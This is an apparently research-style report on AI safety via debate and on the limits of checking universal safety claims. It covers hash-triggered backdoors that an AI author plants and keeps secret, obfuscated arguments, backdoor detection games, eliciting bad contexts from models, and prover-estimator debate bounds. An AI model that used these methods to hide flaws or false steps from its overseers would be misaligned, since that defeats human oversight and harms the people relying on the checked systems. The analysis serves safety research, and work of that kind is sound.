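| No intruder succeeds more than 1% of the time | ∀ strategies, probability of entry ≤ 1% | Refuter: a strategy; judge: repeated trials | One, or live play |
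| The network is safe on texts of any length | ∀x of any length, S(y, x) = 1 | Refuter: a bad text, possibly too long to read | One, if the judge can finish the check |

### Harms that pass every check

Every debate in the table relies on S to detect the harm. Suppose the door program keeps an accurate log of who enters each room, and a manager uses it to find out which employees visit the union representative. The program handles all 2^64 requests correctly, so S(y, x) = 1 for each. The refuter may know how the manager uses the log, but it loses because it has no request with S(y, x) = 0 to submit.

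Franco and Gershenson describe a similar situation, in which Alice and Bob agree that a program is safe because neither sees the harm it does to Eve. They consider deciding what counts as dangerous to be more an ethical and philosophical problem than a computational one, and their theorems assume that someone has already identified a dangerous program.

A check can also fail because it covers too small a system. Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose the door program correctly opens every door when the fire alarm sounds, and the kitchen controller correctly sounds the alarm when it detects smoke. An intruder can then get in by making smoke in the kitchen. Neither program has a counterexample under its own check, so the refuter needs a check that covers both.

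No procedure can confirm that S includes everything the company cares about. Kress-Gazit and Torfah call a specification complete if every system that satisfies it also does what its user intended, and they note that nobody can define completeness formally because it depends on the user's intentions. In one of their examples, a controller must grant each of two processes access to a shared resource after a request, but never both at once. A controller that alternates between the two satisfies these rules but also grants access that nobody has requested.

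The company can let the refuter object to S itself. If the officer agrees that the log is unacceptable after hearing how the manager uses it, the company can add that judgement to the check and hold a new debate. This works only for harms that the judge recognises once somebody explains them. Irving and colleagues warn that some sound arguments may depend on ways of reasoning that people don't yet understand, and that a debater may be unable to convince the judge of them. If the officer remains unconvinced, the revised check still returns 1, and the refuter loses even if it is right about the harm.

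## What if a counterexample exists and the refuter cannot find it?

The refuter can also lose when S is exactly right and a single request would prove the program unsafe, because it may not have that request. If the refuter has such a request, it sends it and the judge rules "unsafe". If only the defender has one, or nobody does, the refuter passes and the judge rules "safe". The judge therefore can't tell from a pass whether the defender is hiding a flaw, the program has a flaw that nobody knows how to trigger, or the program has no flaw.

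Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs each have one flaw. The refuter can find 60 of the flaws, all honest mistakes. Defenders planted another 30 that only they can trigger, and nobody knows how to trigger the other 10. The debate exposes 60 programs and passes 940, so a program that passes has a 4.3% chance of having a flaw, down from 10%. But planted flaws now make up 75% of the remaining flaws, up from 30%.

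### A door that opens for one hash

A defender can use a cryptographic hash function to plant a flaw that only it can trigger. Such a function turns any input into a short string called its hash, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. Computing a hash takes a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody has published a way to find an input with a given hash much faster than trying inputs one by one.

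Suppose the door's requests are also 256 bits long. Besides applying its normal rules, the program grants access whenever the hash of the request equals a constant c stored in the code. The AI that wrote the program picked a random request w without a valid credential and stored its hash as c. A judge who received w could confirm the flaw by hashing it once and checking the register. The refuter has to find w, or another request with the same hash, among about 10^77 requests. A million machines each trying a billion requests a second would need about 4 × 10^54 years to try them all.

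The refuter can object that the line with the constant looks suspicious, but that objection loses in the one-move debate. It also isn't conclusive, because an author who got c by tossing 256 coins would deliver a program that looks just like this one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that without w, nobody can feasibly tell the two kinds of constant apart. If the hash function behaves like a random one, there is a 63% chance that at least one request has the coin-tossed hash. In that case the program is almost certainly unsafe, though nobody knows a request that shows it. Otherwise no request has that hash, and the extra line does nothing.

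A bad request that nobody knows does little harm at a door, because an intruder can't send it deliberately and a random request has only about a one in 10^77 chance of matching c. An unknown counterexample matters more for the evacuation plan, since a fire can start somewhere nobody thought of.

The defender of the hash door has reason to keep w secret, because revealing it would lose the debate and give up a way into the building. If the judge asks whether the defender knows a bad request, the defender can answer "no" without risk, because nobody can check the answer.

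### Why a faster refuter does not help

Equal ability is not enough for the refuter to find the request that opens the hash door. Suppose the refuter is an exact copy of the defender, running on the same hardware. The defender picked a request and computed its hash. The copy does not know which request that was, so it has to search through 10^77 of them. The defender's advantage comes from knowing this secret, so it would keep that advantage even against a much faster refuter. A million times more computing power would only reduce a 256-bit search to about 236 bits.

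More computing power helps with many ordinary flaws. A reply in the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers tasks such as finding the best example of something, where more work keeps producing better answers. On such tasks, the judge can give the refuter more resources and see whether the verdict changes. That test fails when a search yields nothing until it succeeds. A refuter that has tried 10^30 requests on the hash door has no partial result to show the judge, and its next attempt is no more promising than its first.

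### False steps that nobody can find

Sometimes the refuter knows that a counterexample exists but can't say where it is. Suppose somebody multiplies two secret primes to make a 617-digit number N and gives both debaters only N. Alice claims that N has no factor except 1 and itself. She divides the possible factors into a million intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. At most two of these million claims are false, because N has only two such factors.

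Bob can quickly prove that Alice is wrong somewhere, since fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor. But he can't tell which of her claims about intervals is false. If he could do so reliably, he could divide that interval into a million parts, pick the part that contains a factor, and repeat until he had a factor of N, after about a hundred rounds. Nobody has published a feasible way for an ordinary computer to factor a suitably chosen number of this size. If the judge picks an interval at random, the chance that it contains a factor is at most two in a million, and the judge would still have to find the factor.

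Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), gave the name "obfuscated argument" to an argument like Alice's, which has a false step that neither debater can feasibly locate. Alice's claim has the same form as a universal safety claim, with possible factors as inputs and a single division as the check. It differs from the hash door in what each side knows:

| | Hash door | Factoring |
|---|---|---|
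| Does the defender know a counterexample? | Yes | No |
| Does the refuter know that one exists? | No | Yes |
| How would the judge check it? | One hash and one lookup | One division |
| Would the defender's notes reveal it? | Yes, if they are complete | No |

If Alice had made N from primes she chose, she would know its factors and be in the same position as the hash door's defender.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would defeat a debate. Bob could explain to the judge that a mistake in his short proof would be easy to find, while a factor of N would not be, so the lack of an objection is better evidence for his argument than for Alice's. In this case the judge can also run the fast test itself. But Alice would still win the one-move debate, because the test doesn't produce a factor.

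They also give a way to obfuscate any false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that nobody can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. She then claims "A is true" and "if A is true, so is F". Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody knows which. She can split each claim again using a new uncertain statement. To defend A, for example, she picks B and claims both "if B is true, so is A" and "if the former claim is true, so is A". After 20 rounds of splitting, she has 1,048,576 claims. Exactly one is false, and as far as anyone can tell, it is equally likely to be any of them.

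This was a practical problem in their experiments with human debaters. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments didn't look very different. Two that they had written out less than halfway already had about 30 steps each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step. The team had not tested systematically whether other experts could spot the dishonest arguments.

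A judge who checks steps at random will find that every step of the honest argument is correct, and almost every step of the dishonest one. With one false step in a million, a thousand random checks have a 0.1% chance of hitting it. Barnes and Christiano therefore trust only arguments that are small enough for such checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They conclude that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class that resembles NP except that the judge may toss coins and accept a small chance of error. The original theorem, which assumed unlimited debaters, reached all of PSPACE. A bad door request is still a proof that such a judge can check. (Later protocols, such as prover-estimator debate, try to recover some of this loss.)

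The refuter may also know something that it can't explain step by step. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many answers without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check. A refuter that has seen thousands of sabotaged programs might recognise another one this way, but it would still lose if it couldn't produce a bad request.

### Does the model behave well on every prompt?

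A counterexample to a claim about a model's behaviour is a prompt. In *Eliciting bad contexts*, Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) consider an AI agent that behaves well in one context but in some sense knows of a related context in which it would misbehave, for example by ignoring a security bug. They want a method that starts from the harmless context and produces the bad one. The only difficulty is finding the bad context, because anyone could then confirm it by running the model on it and reading the output.

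The refuter has an advantage here that it lacks with the hash door, because if the model has learned the bad context, that information must be somewhere in its weights, which its developer can inspect. Irving, Bloom and Korbak therefore hope that white-box methods, which use a model's internal calculations as well as its replies, will help. One idea is to identify internal signals that accompany bad behaviour and then search for text that activates them. None of these methods worked when they wrote the post in January 2025. A working method could also improve debate by exposing strong objections that a refuter had learned not to make.

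A model might also know that some bad context exists without being able to write it. For example, it might recognise next year's news but be unable to compose it today. Irving, Bloom and Korbak doubt that such cases make up most of the problem, and expect that solving the other cases alone would remove a lot of risk.

When a claim covers every prompt, counterexamples can also be too easy to find, because they include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its training. A comment on the post cites evidence that someone who controls the numbers representing one position in a model's input can dictate about 124 tokens (words or parts of words) of output half the time. An attacker who can only choose text has less control but can still do a lot. If the claim covers every possible string, the refuter will win almost every debate, and the developer will learn little about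 how the model behaves when nobody is attacking it. The claim should therefore cover a narrower set of inputs that excludes jailbreaks. Irving, Bloom and Korbak believe that a sensible definition of such a set exists, but they don't have one yet.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

Instead of finding the bad input in advance, the company could try to recognise it when somebody sends it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game between an attacker and a detector. (They call the detector the "defender", but it is on the refuter's side.)

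1. The attacker chooses an original program f and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. The game draws a trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a changed program f* that gives a different answer from f on x*, but differs from f with probability at most ε on a random input.
4. The detector receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which it is.

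The detector can read the whole program. A class of programs is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detector wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

A detector with unlimited computing power can do well if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the class's VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how varied the programs in a class are, as the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The detector's chance of error is roughly proportional to the VC dimension times ε. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and a change affects one input in a billion, the chance of error is on the order of one in a million. The detector observes how the program behaves on random inputs, predicts its answer on the suspect input, and repeats this several times. It flags the input if most of the predictions differ from the program's actual answer.

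This method can take exponential time. If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a class of programs from examples, then a polynomial-time detector exists for that class. But for programs in general, cryptographic assumptions imply that a program can have hidden behaviour that no efficient detector can find, even when given both the code and the trigger.

Detection can be very fast for some simple classes, such as decision trees. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. A random input reaches a given leaf 30 checks deep with probability one in 2^30, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million needs 30 or more checks. A change that affects very few inputs has to involve a deep leaf in either the original tree or the changed one. The detector can therefore flag inputs that reach unusually deep leaves, without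 testing the tree on any other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the program reached its answer.

These positive results assume a randomly chosen trigger, which limits what they mean for debate. Christiano and colleagues make this assumption because an attacker who could choose the trigger would find it too easy to hide a flaw. But whoever writes a door program does choose the trigger, and when a model learns to behave differently outside training, nobody picks its trigger at random. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge this as a flaw in the analogy with deceptive AI systems.

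The company can defend the hash door more simply by doing its own credential lookup before the lock opens, which blocks w whenever it arrives. This works only if S is fast enough to run on each request. It doesn't work if the security officer is asleep when a request claims an emergency, or if the output is a law already in force.

### Making a hidden flaw easier to expose

The most direct remedy is to give the refuter the defender's working. If the AI's notes record how it chose w, the refuter can copy w from them and win. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues say that a detector with the secret key used to build the programs in their impossibility result could easily spot the trigger. They suggest that access to a model's entire training process might be enough to overcome obfuscation.

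The notes have to be complete, though, and an AI may be able to choose w without writing it down. The refuter would then have to read the AI's internal states, which requires the white-box methods that Irving, Bloom and Korbak were still looking for. Even perfect access to the AI's notes and internal states would not reveal w if the AI never knew it. An intruder could choose w, compute c and persuade the AI to include only c in the program. Likewise, in the factoring example, Alice's notes contain no factor for Bob to find.

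The judge could instead reject any program that contains a constant its author can't explain. Cryptographers often take constants from a public source for this reason. SHA-256, for example, uses digits from the square and cube roots of small prime numbers. If the door's constant had to be the first 256 bits of π, the author could no longer start from w and compute c. The program would probably still have a bad request, but nobody would know which request it was. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* likewise distinguishes hash puzzles with a fixed target, which even the author can't easily solve, from puzzles whose author chooses the target.

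Such a rule would also reject many harmless programs, since software often stores random-looking constants such as the hash of an administrator's password. No neural network would pass, because each consists of billions of numbers that nobody can explain one by one. The program's author may also be able to choose among explanations for a constant. A thousand equally plausible public sources would give the author about ten bits of freedom, which is useless against a 256-bit hash but could matter for a shorter constant. UK AISI points out a similar weakness in a proposal to limit an AI's free choices by requiring its answer to have a certain hash, since the AI could keep rewording the answer it wants until the hash fits.

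A stricter judge could make the defender justify every line of the program. Checking a credential doesn't require comparing a hash of the whole request with a constant c, so the defender would have to invent a purpose for that line or delete it. The company can ask for a version without the line even if it never learns whether c hides anything. But this reverses the burden of proof, because a safe program fails if the defender can't justify every line. Long justifications can also be obfuscated arguments, so the rule works best for short programs.

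Automatic warnings about rarely used code also have limits. They would flag honest rules for rare emergencies, since almost no request reaches those either. They can also miss a rare difference in behavior. Christiano and colleagues give a logical formula that differs from a simpler one on exactly one input, yet when the input is random, every gate in the formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight. A detector that looks for rare patterns would therefore find nothing unusual.

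Restricting how a program or model is built might make counterexamples harder to hide. UK AISI notes that most encryption techniques require large circuits and asks whether the results on how hard it is to detect backdoors would change for models made of a small circuit on top of simpler learned functions. The question is open. For the door program, the company could at least forbid hash functions and require simple comparisons.

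### What the argument assumes about cryptography

The hash door depends on a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on random inputs. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. The factoring example assumes that factoring is infeasible for the debaters, which would be false if they had a large quantum computer. The general result about undetectable hidden behaviour needs one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same size and behaviour.

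In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm in the statement. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects reactions from people in the field. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who says he was briefed, tells people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring, or elliptic curves. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda suspects 256-bit elliptic curves and thinks RSA might be fine for now. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

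If factoring became feasible, Bob could find a factor of N and win. Alice could still use the recipe with A and B, because it works with any statements that the debaters can't settle. Weaknesses in elliptic curves could also affect the result about hidden behaviour, since the 2021 obfuscation method that Christiano and colleagues cite relies partly on those curves.

None of the published results breaks the hash door. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. One of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, relies entirely on hash functions for its security. An earlier report, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), describes a new attack on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Anthropic's November results concern lattices, another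 source of one-way functions. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the new quantum attack would need vastly more computation against current standards than the best earlier attacks. Anthropic found no better attack using ordinary computers.

Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who mentions the possibility that AI will undermine all the hard problems, or that we live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world where one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography, such as RSA, does not. In that world, a defender could still hide w. If AI broke one-way functions too, a refuter that knew the method could work back from c to a bad request.

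The company would also need a refuter that is allowed to use the method. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A refuter built on one of these models might therefore refuse to search for w.

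## Can other debate rules catch a flaw that the refuter cannot locate?

In the one-move debate, a refuter that can't send a bad request loses, even if it can prove that one exists. Researchers have proposed three other sets of rules under which it could win without sending one. These rules apply to arguments in which a defender, Alice, splits her claim into smaller claims until a human can judge one directly. The refuter, Bob, suspects that one of the smaller claims is false but doesn't know which.

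### Trapdoor questions

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a way for Bob to test whether Alice can answer the questions her argument depends on. In the factoring example, she claims that none of her million intervals contains a factor of N. Bob secretly picks two large primes, multiplies them, gives the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate, and asks whether a certain interval contains one of its factors. If the copy answers "no" about an interval that contains one of his primes, Bob shows the judge the prime and wins. This is called a trapdoor question because it is hard for everyone except the person who made it.

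The method works only if Bob can make questions whose answers he knows, and if Alice can't tell them from the real ones. Both conditions hold for factoring if he picks his primes the same way as whoever made N. If his primes followed a different pattern, the copy might recognise the test and say "I don't know", while Alice kept claiming to know about N.

For some hash puzzles, Bob can't make a trapdoor question. Suppose the solver gets a random string x and must find a string w such that hashing x and w together produces 128 zeros. Bob would need an x with a matching w, and finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts, as many as solving the puzzle. But if the target is a random-looking hash instead of 128 zeros, Bob can pick x and w, compute their hash and use that as the target. Without w, nobody can feasibly tell his puzzle from a random one.

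One idea in the post is to give Bob the same freedom in other problems by letting him reverse the question. He would pick a problem and a possible solution at random, and if the solution failed, he would ask for something that fails in that way. This can make an easy question intractable. For example, a computer can quickly decide whether a map has a route of at most k steps between two points, but deciding whether it has a route of more than k steps that never visits a point twice is NP-hard, so even an honest Alice might have to say "I don't know".

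A dishonest Alice can also answer "I don't know". Under the proposed rules, if the fresh copy gives that answer, Bob has to go back and choose one of Alice's original claims, so he has gained nothing. When a reader raised this problem, someone conceded in the discussion that nobody on the project knew how to make the protocol work. Repeated "I don't know" answers would count against Alice only if Bob's questions were about as hard as hers, and the researchers had no useful way to formalise that condition.

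Trapdoor questions would help even less with the hash door. The refuter could write its own door program around a request it knows, then ask a fresh copy of the defender whether that program is safe. If the copy said "safe", the refuter would have shown that the defender can't reliably judge whether programs of this kind are safe. But the company would still have no bad request for the program it wants to install. The test also wouldn't expose a defender that planted w, because that defender's secret is only about its own program.

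### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob no longer has to pick out the false claim. Alice is the prover and chooses which claim to debate next. Bob is the estimator and only has to say how probable her claims are. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob states the probability that the main claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, which also gives a probability for each subclaim.
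3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 on that subclaim until they reach one that a human can judge.

Alice earns points by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors. In each round, subclaims are randomly set to true or false according to Bob's probabilities, and the conclusion they support is compared with his earlier estimate for the claim. In the last round, his estimate is compared with the human's answer. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first estimate matches her answer.

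Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says the main claim is false and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. His estimates are consistent if he treats the false subclaim as equally likely to be any of the ten, because the main claim then fails in every case. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim to dispute, where Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that subclaim into ten in the same way, the error shrinks to about one point. Neither debater has found the flaw, but Bob wins because Alice can't point to a serious mistake in his probabilities.

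Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare the problem of a flaw that the refuter cannot locate to reviewing code that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, and a reviewer can refuse to believe that it works even if nobody, perhaps not even its author, could say where the bugs are.

The paper proves that for any strategy Alice might use, some Bob can produce probabilities that she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. Bob needs more computing power than Alice by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. That part of the factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so Alice can use only a few subclaims per round.

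The proof's method for building this Bob is impractical. It repeatedly corrects his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, and each correction requires the true answers, which take exponential time to compute. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training produces him. UK AISI lists finding a faster construction as an open problem and suspects that exponential time is unavoidable in general.

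Bob also has to know what Alice knows. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader asks what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replies that the theory assumes the two are similar models. If Bob can also read Alice's thoughts or context, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him, but this fails if she is a stronger or very different model. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the hash door, where only the defender knows w.

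### When an honest argument fails

An honest Alice can also lose this debate. Suppose her main claim is true and depends on ten subclaims, all true. A dishonest Bob says that the main claim is false and that one subclaim is false, giving each a 10% chance of being the false one. An honest Bob would give the same estimates if one subclaim really were false and he couldn't tell which. Alice can show at most that one of these estimates is off by 10 percentage points. The rules can't distinguish the two cases, so they reject her argument in both.

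The paper's guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable at a given step if errors of at most ε in the probability of every subclaim change the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. If all ten subclaims are needed, ρ is 10. Developers may also need on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal from an argument with d rounds, which is a million debates for six rounds with ρ = 10.

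The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that broke its main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and co-wrote the corrected version, published in July 2026.

Instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because it leads the judge to reject true claims, not to accept false ones. UK AISI expects most real computations to have at least one unstable step. For example, a debater might first have to interpret the question, and a mistake there would invalidate every later step. UK AISI's researchers hope that a weaker condition than stability is enough to rule out intentional mistakes, but they haven't proved this.

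Even for stable arguments, the guarantee is an average over many questions. If training reaches a state where Bob's reply to Alice's strategy is nearly optimal, and her strategy is nearly optimal given his replies, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. With ε = 0.1%, this is more than 99.5%. But the company needs a verdict on one program, and the question about that program could be one she answers incorrectly.

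In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions, using language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models didn't learn reliably either. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator put nearly every probability close to 50%. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, but they also list small models and shallow debates among the likely causes. Their results show how hard it is to get small models to play the game. They never tested an argument with a deliberately hidden flaw, so the results provide little evidence about whether the game exposes obfuscated arguments.

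Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscation problem with Paul Christiano in 2020, writes in the discussion that the protocol doesn't solve the examples they gave then. The stability condition excludes any argument that needs every step to be right. An argument that a program is safe on every request has that form, with one step for each request.

### Measuring how fragile an argument is

Li and colleagues give the choice of subclaim back to Bob, but he doesn't need to know which one is false. He picks at random, with probabilities that depend on how the subclaims support the conclusion. Before picking, he may object that the argument is too fragile, and Alice loses if he is right.

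Suppose the claim is that most of 90 published papers support some statistical assumption, and Alice says that 60 do. If the claim is false, at most 45 support it, so she has misreported at least 15 of the 60. Bob checks one of the 60 at random and catches her with probability at least 15/60, or 1 in 4. If she instead says that 50 out of 99 do, a single misreported paper is enough to make the claim false. Bob then has only a 1 in 50 chance of picking that paper, and he would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

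Fractional block sensitivity extends this calculation to any rule for combining answers. Call a set of Alice's answers a sensitive block if reversing all of them reverses the conclusion. Give every sensitive block B a weight w_B, so that the blocks containing any one answer have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible total weight:

maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B,

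subject to w_B ≥ 0 for every B, and Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain answer i, for every i.

Allowing only weights of 0 and 1 gives an older measure, block sensitivity (*Rational degree is polynomially related to degree*, 2026). This is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. In a debate, it is the number of separate places where Alice could hide a decisive lie. Fractional weights also take overlapping blocks into account.

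In the example with 60 supporting papers, every sensitive block contains at least 15 of the 60 "yes" answers. The blocks containing any one of these answers can have a total weight of at most 1, so all the blocks together can have a total weight of at most 60/15 = 4. Spreading the weight evenly over all groups of 15 "yes" answers reaches this limit, so the maximum is exactly 4. For the claim of 50 out of 99, the maximum is 50.

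Bob gets his probabilities from the dual of this linear program. He gives each answer i a weight t_i ≥ 0 and minimizes the total weight, subject to the weights in every sensitive block adding up to at least 1. By a standard theorem, this minimum equals the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. If he picks answer i with probability t_i/ρ, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking an answer from any given sensitive block. In the example, each of the 60 answers has weight 1/15, and Bob picks each with probability 1/60. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013) uses the same kind of weights for a checker that reads a few random bits of a string and rejects if any bit differs from its expected value.

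A full debate has d rounds and a limit ρ on sensitivity:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. She loses if her answers don't support what she said about the claim.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of the argument at her answers. If it exceeds ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random using the dual weights, and they move on to that one.
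4. After d rounds, the human judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

If Alice's main claim is false, some of her answers about the subclaims must be false too. Correcting all of them would reverse the conclusion, so together they form a sensitive block. Bob therefore picks a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies in every round, so the human catches Alice with a probability of at least

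ρ^(−d).

With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, the chance of catching her in one run is 1 in 64, so 300 repetitions would catch her about 99% of the time. If each claim rests on 90 papers or subclaims, checking exhaustively would mean checking 90³ = 729,000 claims at the lowest level.

Stability and fractional block sensitivity are the same condition, so this protocol handles the same arguments as prover-estimator debate. But its guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honest play is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Bob only has to understand the argument's structure. An honest Alice still has to find an argument below the sensitivity limit and be able to answer every subclaim in it.

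Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better for a given argument if human judgement is a black box. Suppose the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step when the subclaims have their true answers, and each claim at the lowest level asks the human a different question. A checker that must give the right verdict with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whatever the human's answers turn out to be, has to ask at least

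(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

questions. This bound holds even if the checker sees the whole argument in advance and has an honest Bob to help it. If it asks m questions, there is some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion but that it has at most an m/ρ^d chance of touching. If somebody reversed those answers, the checker would usually notice nothing and give the wrong verdict.

### Applying the bound to a universal safety claim

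Li and colleagues point out that an AND of n true answers has sensitivity n, but they don't apply their theorem to universal safety claims. The application below is this report's own derivation from that theorem.

Suppose requests have n bits. The claim that a program is safe on every request is an AND over 2^n answers, one for each check S(y, x) = 1. If all the answers are 1, changing any one of them reverses the conclusion, so each answer is a sensitive block by itself. These blocks don't overlap, so each can have a weight of 1, for a total of 2^n. The total can't be higher because every block contains at least one of the 2^n answers, so the sensitivity at "all safe" is 2^n.

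Alice could make the argument look less fragile by splitting it into halves. In the first round, she claims that the program is safe on all requests beginning with 0 and on all requests beginning with 1. The conclusion then depends on only two answers, so ρ = 2, which is lower than in the example with 60 papers. But she needs n rounds to reach a single request, so d = n and ρ^d is 2^n again. Splitting each claim into four gives ρ^d = 4^(n/2), which is also 2^n.

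There are 1,048,576 possible 20-bit requests. Suppose the program mishandles one of them. At each step, Alice says that both halves are safe, and Bob can only guess which half to pursue. He reaches the bad request only if he guesses correctly 20 times in a row, which happens on average once in 1,048,576 debates. The company would need about 4.8 million debates to catch Alice with 99% probability, which is more than four times the number of checks needed to test every request. Other rules can't help much, since by the lower bound any checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 98% as many checks as there are requests, or about 1.03 million.

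The protocol saves work in the setting Li and colleagues consider because the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. Halving a set of n-bit requests takes n rounds, so the work grows exponentially with the length of a request.

The difficulty comes from flaws that affect only a few inputs. A program that fails on 1% of its inputs is much easier to catch. It mishandles about 10,500 of the 1,048,576 requests, so a tester picking requests at random finds a bad one after about 100 attempts on average. After 459 attempts, the chance of having found one is about 99%. The numbers of attempts would be the same for 64-bit requests. If the company knew that every unsafe program failed on at least 1% of its inputs, every relevant block would contain at least 1% of the answers, and the sensitivity would be 100 however long the requests were.

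### Why one move is still enough for a refuter with the answer

The judge in the one-move debate needs only one check, even for 64-bit requests. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which applies to a checker that starts with no knowledge of the human's answers and has to find the flaw by asking questions. A refuter that already has a bad request doesn't need to search for one.

Reversing the roles in the protocol of Li and colleagues gives the same result, which is again derived from their definitions. If the refuter plays Alice, she claims that the program fails on at least one request. Her claim is an OR over 2^n answers, where the answer is "fails" for request x and "safe" for all the others. Changing her answer about x alone reverses the conclusion. Changing any block of answers that excludes x does not, because x would still be a failure. The sensitivity is therefore 1, and Bob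 checks x with certainty. Splitting the requests into halves leaves the sensitivity at 1 in every round, because only the half that contains x matters.

| Claim that Alice defends | ρ | Rounds d | Debates needed to catch a lie, on average at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 90 papers support an assumption (she says 60 do) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Most of 99 papers support it (she says 50 do) | 50 | 1 | 50 |
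| All 2^20 requests are safe, in one step | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| All 2^20 requests are safe, by halving | 2 | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| All requests are safe, if any unsafe program fails on at least 1% | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Request x is unsafe | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An honest refuter can make the argument in the last row only if it knows x. If nobody has told it x, it has to search for x, like Bob in the rows above, and changing the rules of the debate doesn't remove that search.

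### What escapes the bound

The lower bound is on the number of questions put to a black box, but the door program isn't a black box, because the company can read its forty lines. The bound doesn't limit what an engineer or a proof tool can conclude from that code without testing any requests. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could inspect human judgement in the same way, because that would require something like its source code.

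Code can also reduce the number of questions that people have to answer. The bound assumes that every input leads to a different question, and Li and colleagues note that it no longer holds if many inputs lead to the same one. Suppose a 64-bit request can claim an emergency, and the code shows that the security officer's decision depends only on the hour of the day and which of 50 reasons applies. The officer would then have 1,200 questions to answer instead of 2^64. At two minutes each, they would take 40 hours, and the company would need neither sampling nor a refuter for that part of the check.

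Another way around the problem is to use an oracle with a known mathematical structure, such as the low-degree polynomials that Chen and colleagues consider. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Irving notes that rewriting a problem using polynomials could make almost any argument stable. He adds that the theorem avoids this trick by requiring Alice to be able to answer every subclaim. For a universal safety claim, some of those subclaims would be about sums over exponentially many requests.

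A refuter that knows where programmers usually make mistakes can still find many ordinary flaws in far fewer than 2^n checks, because the bound applies to whichever flaw is worst for a given checker. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob could do better than the bound by using his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or by exploiting her computational limits.

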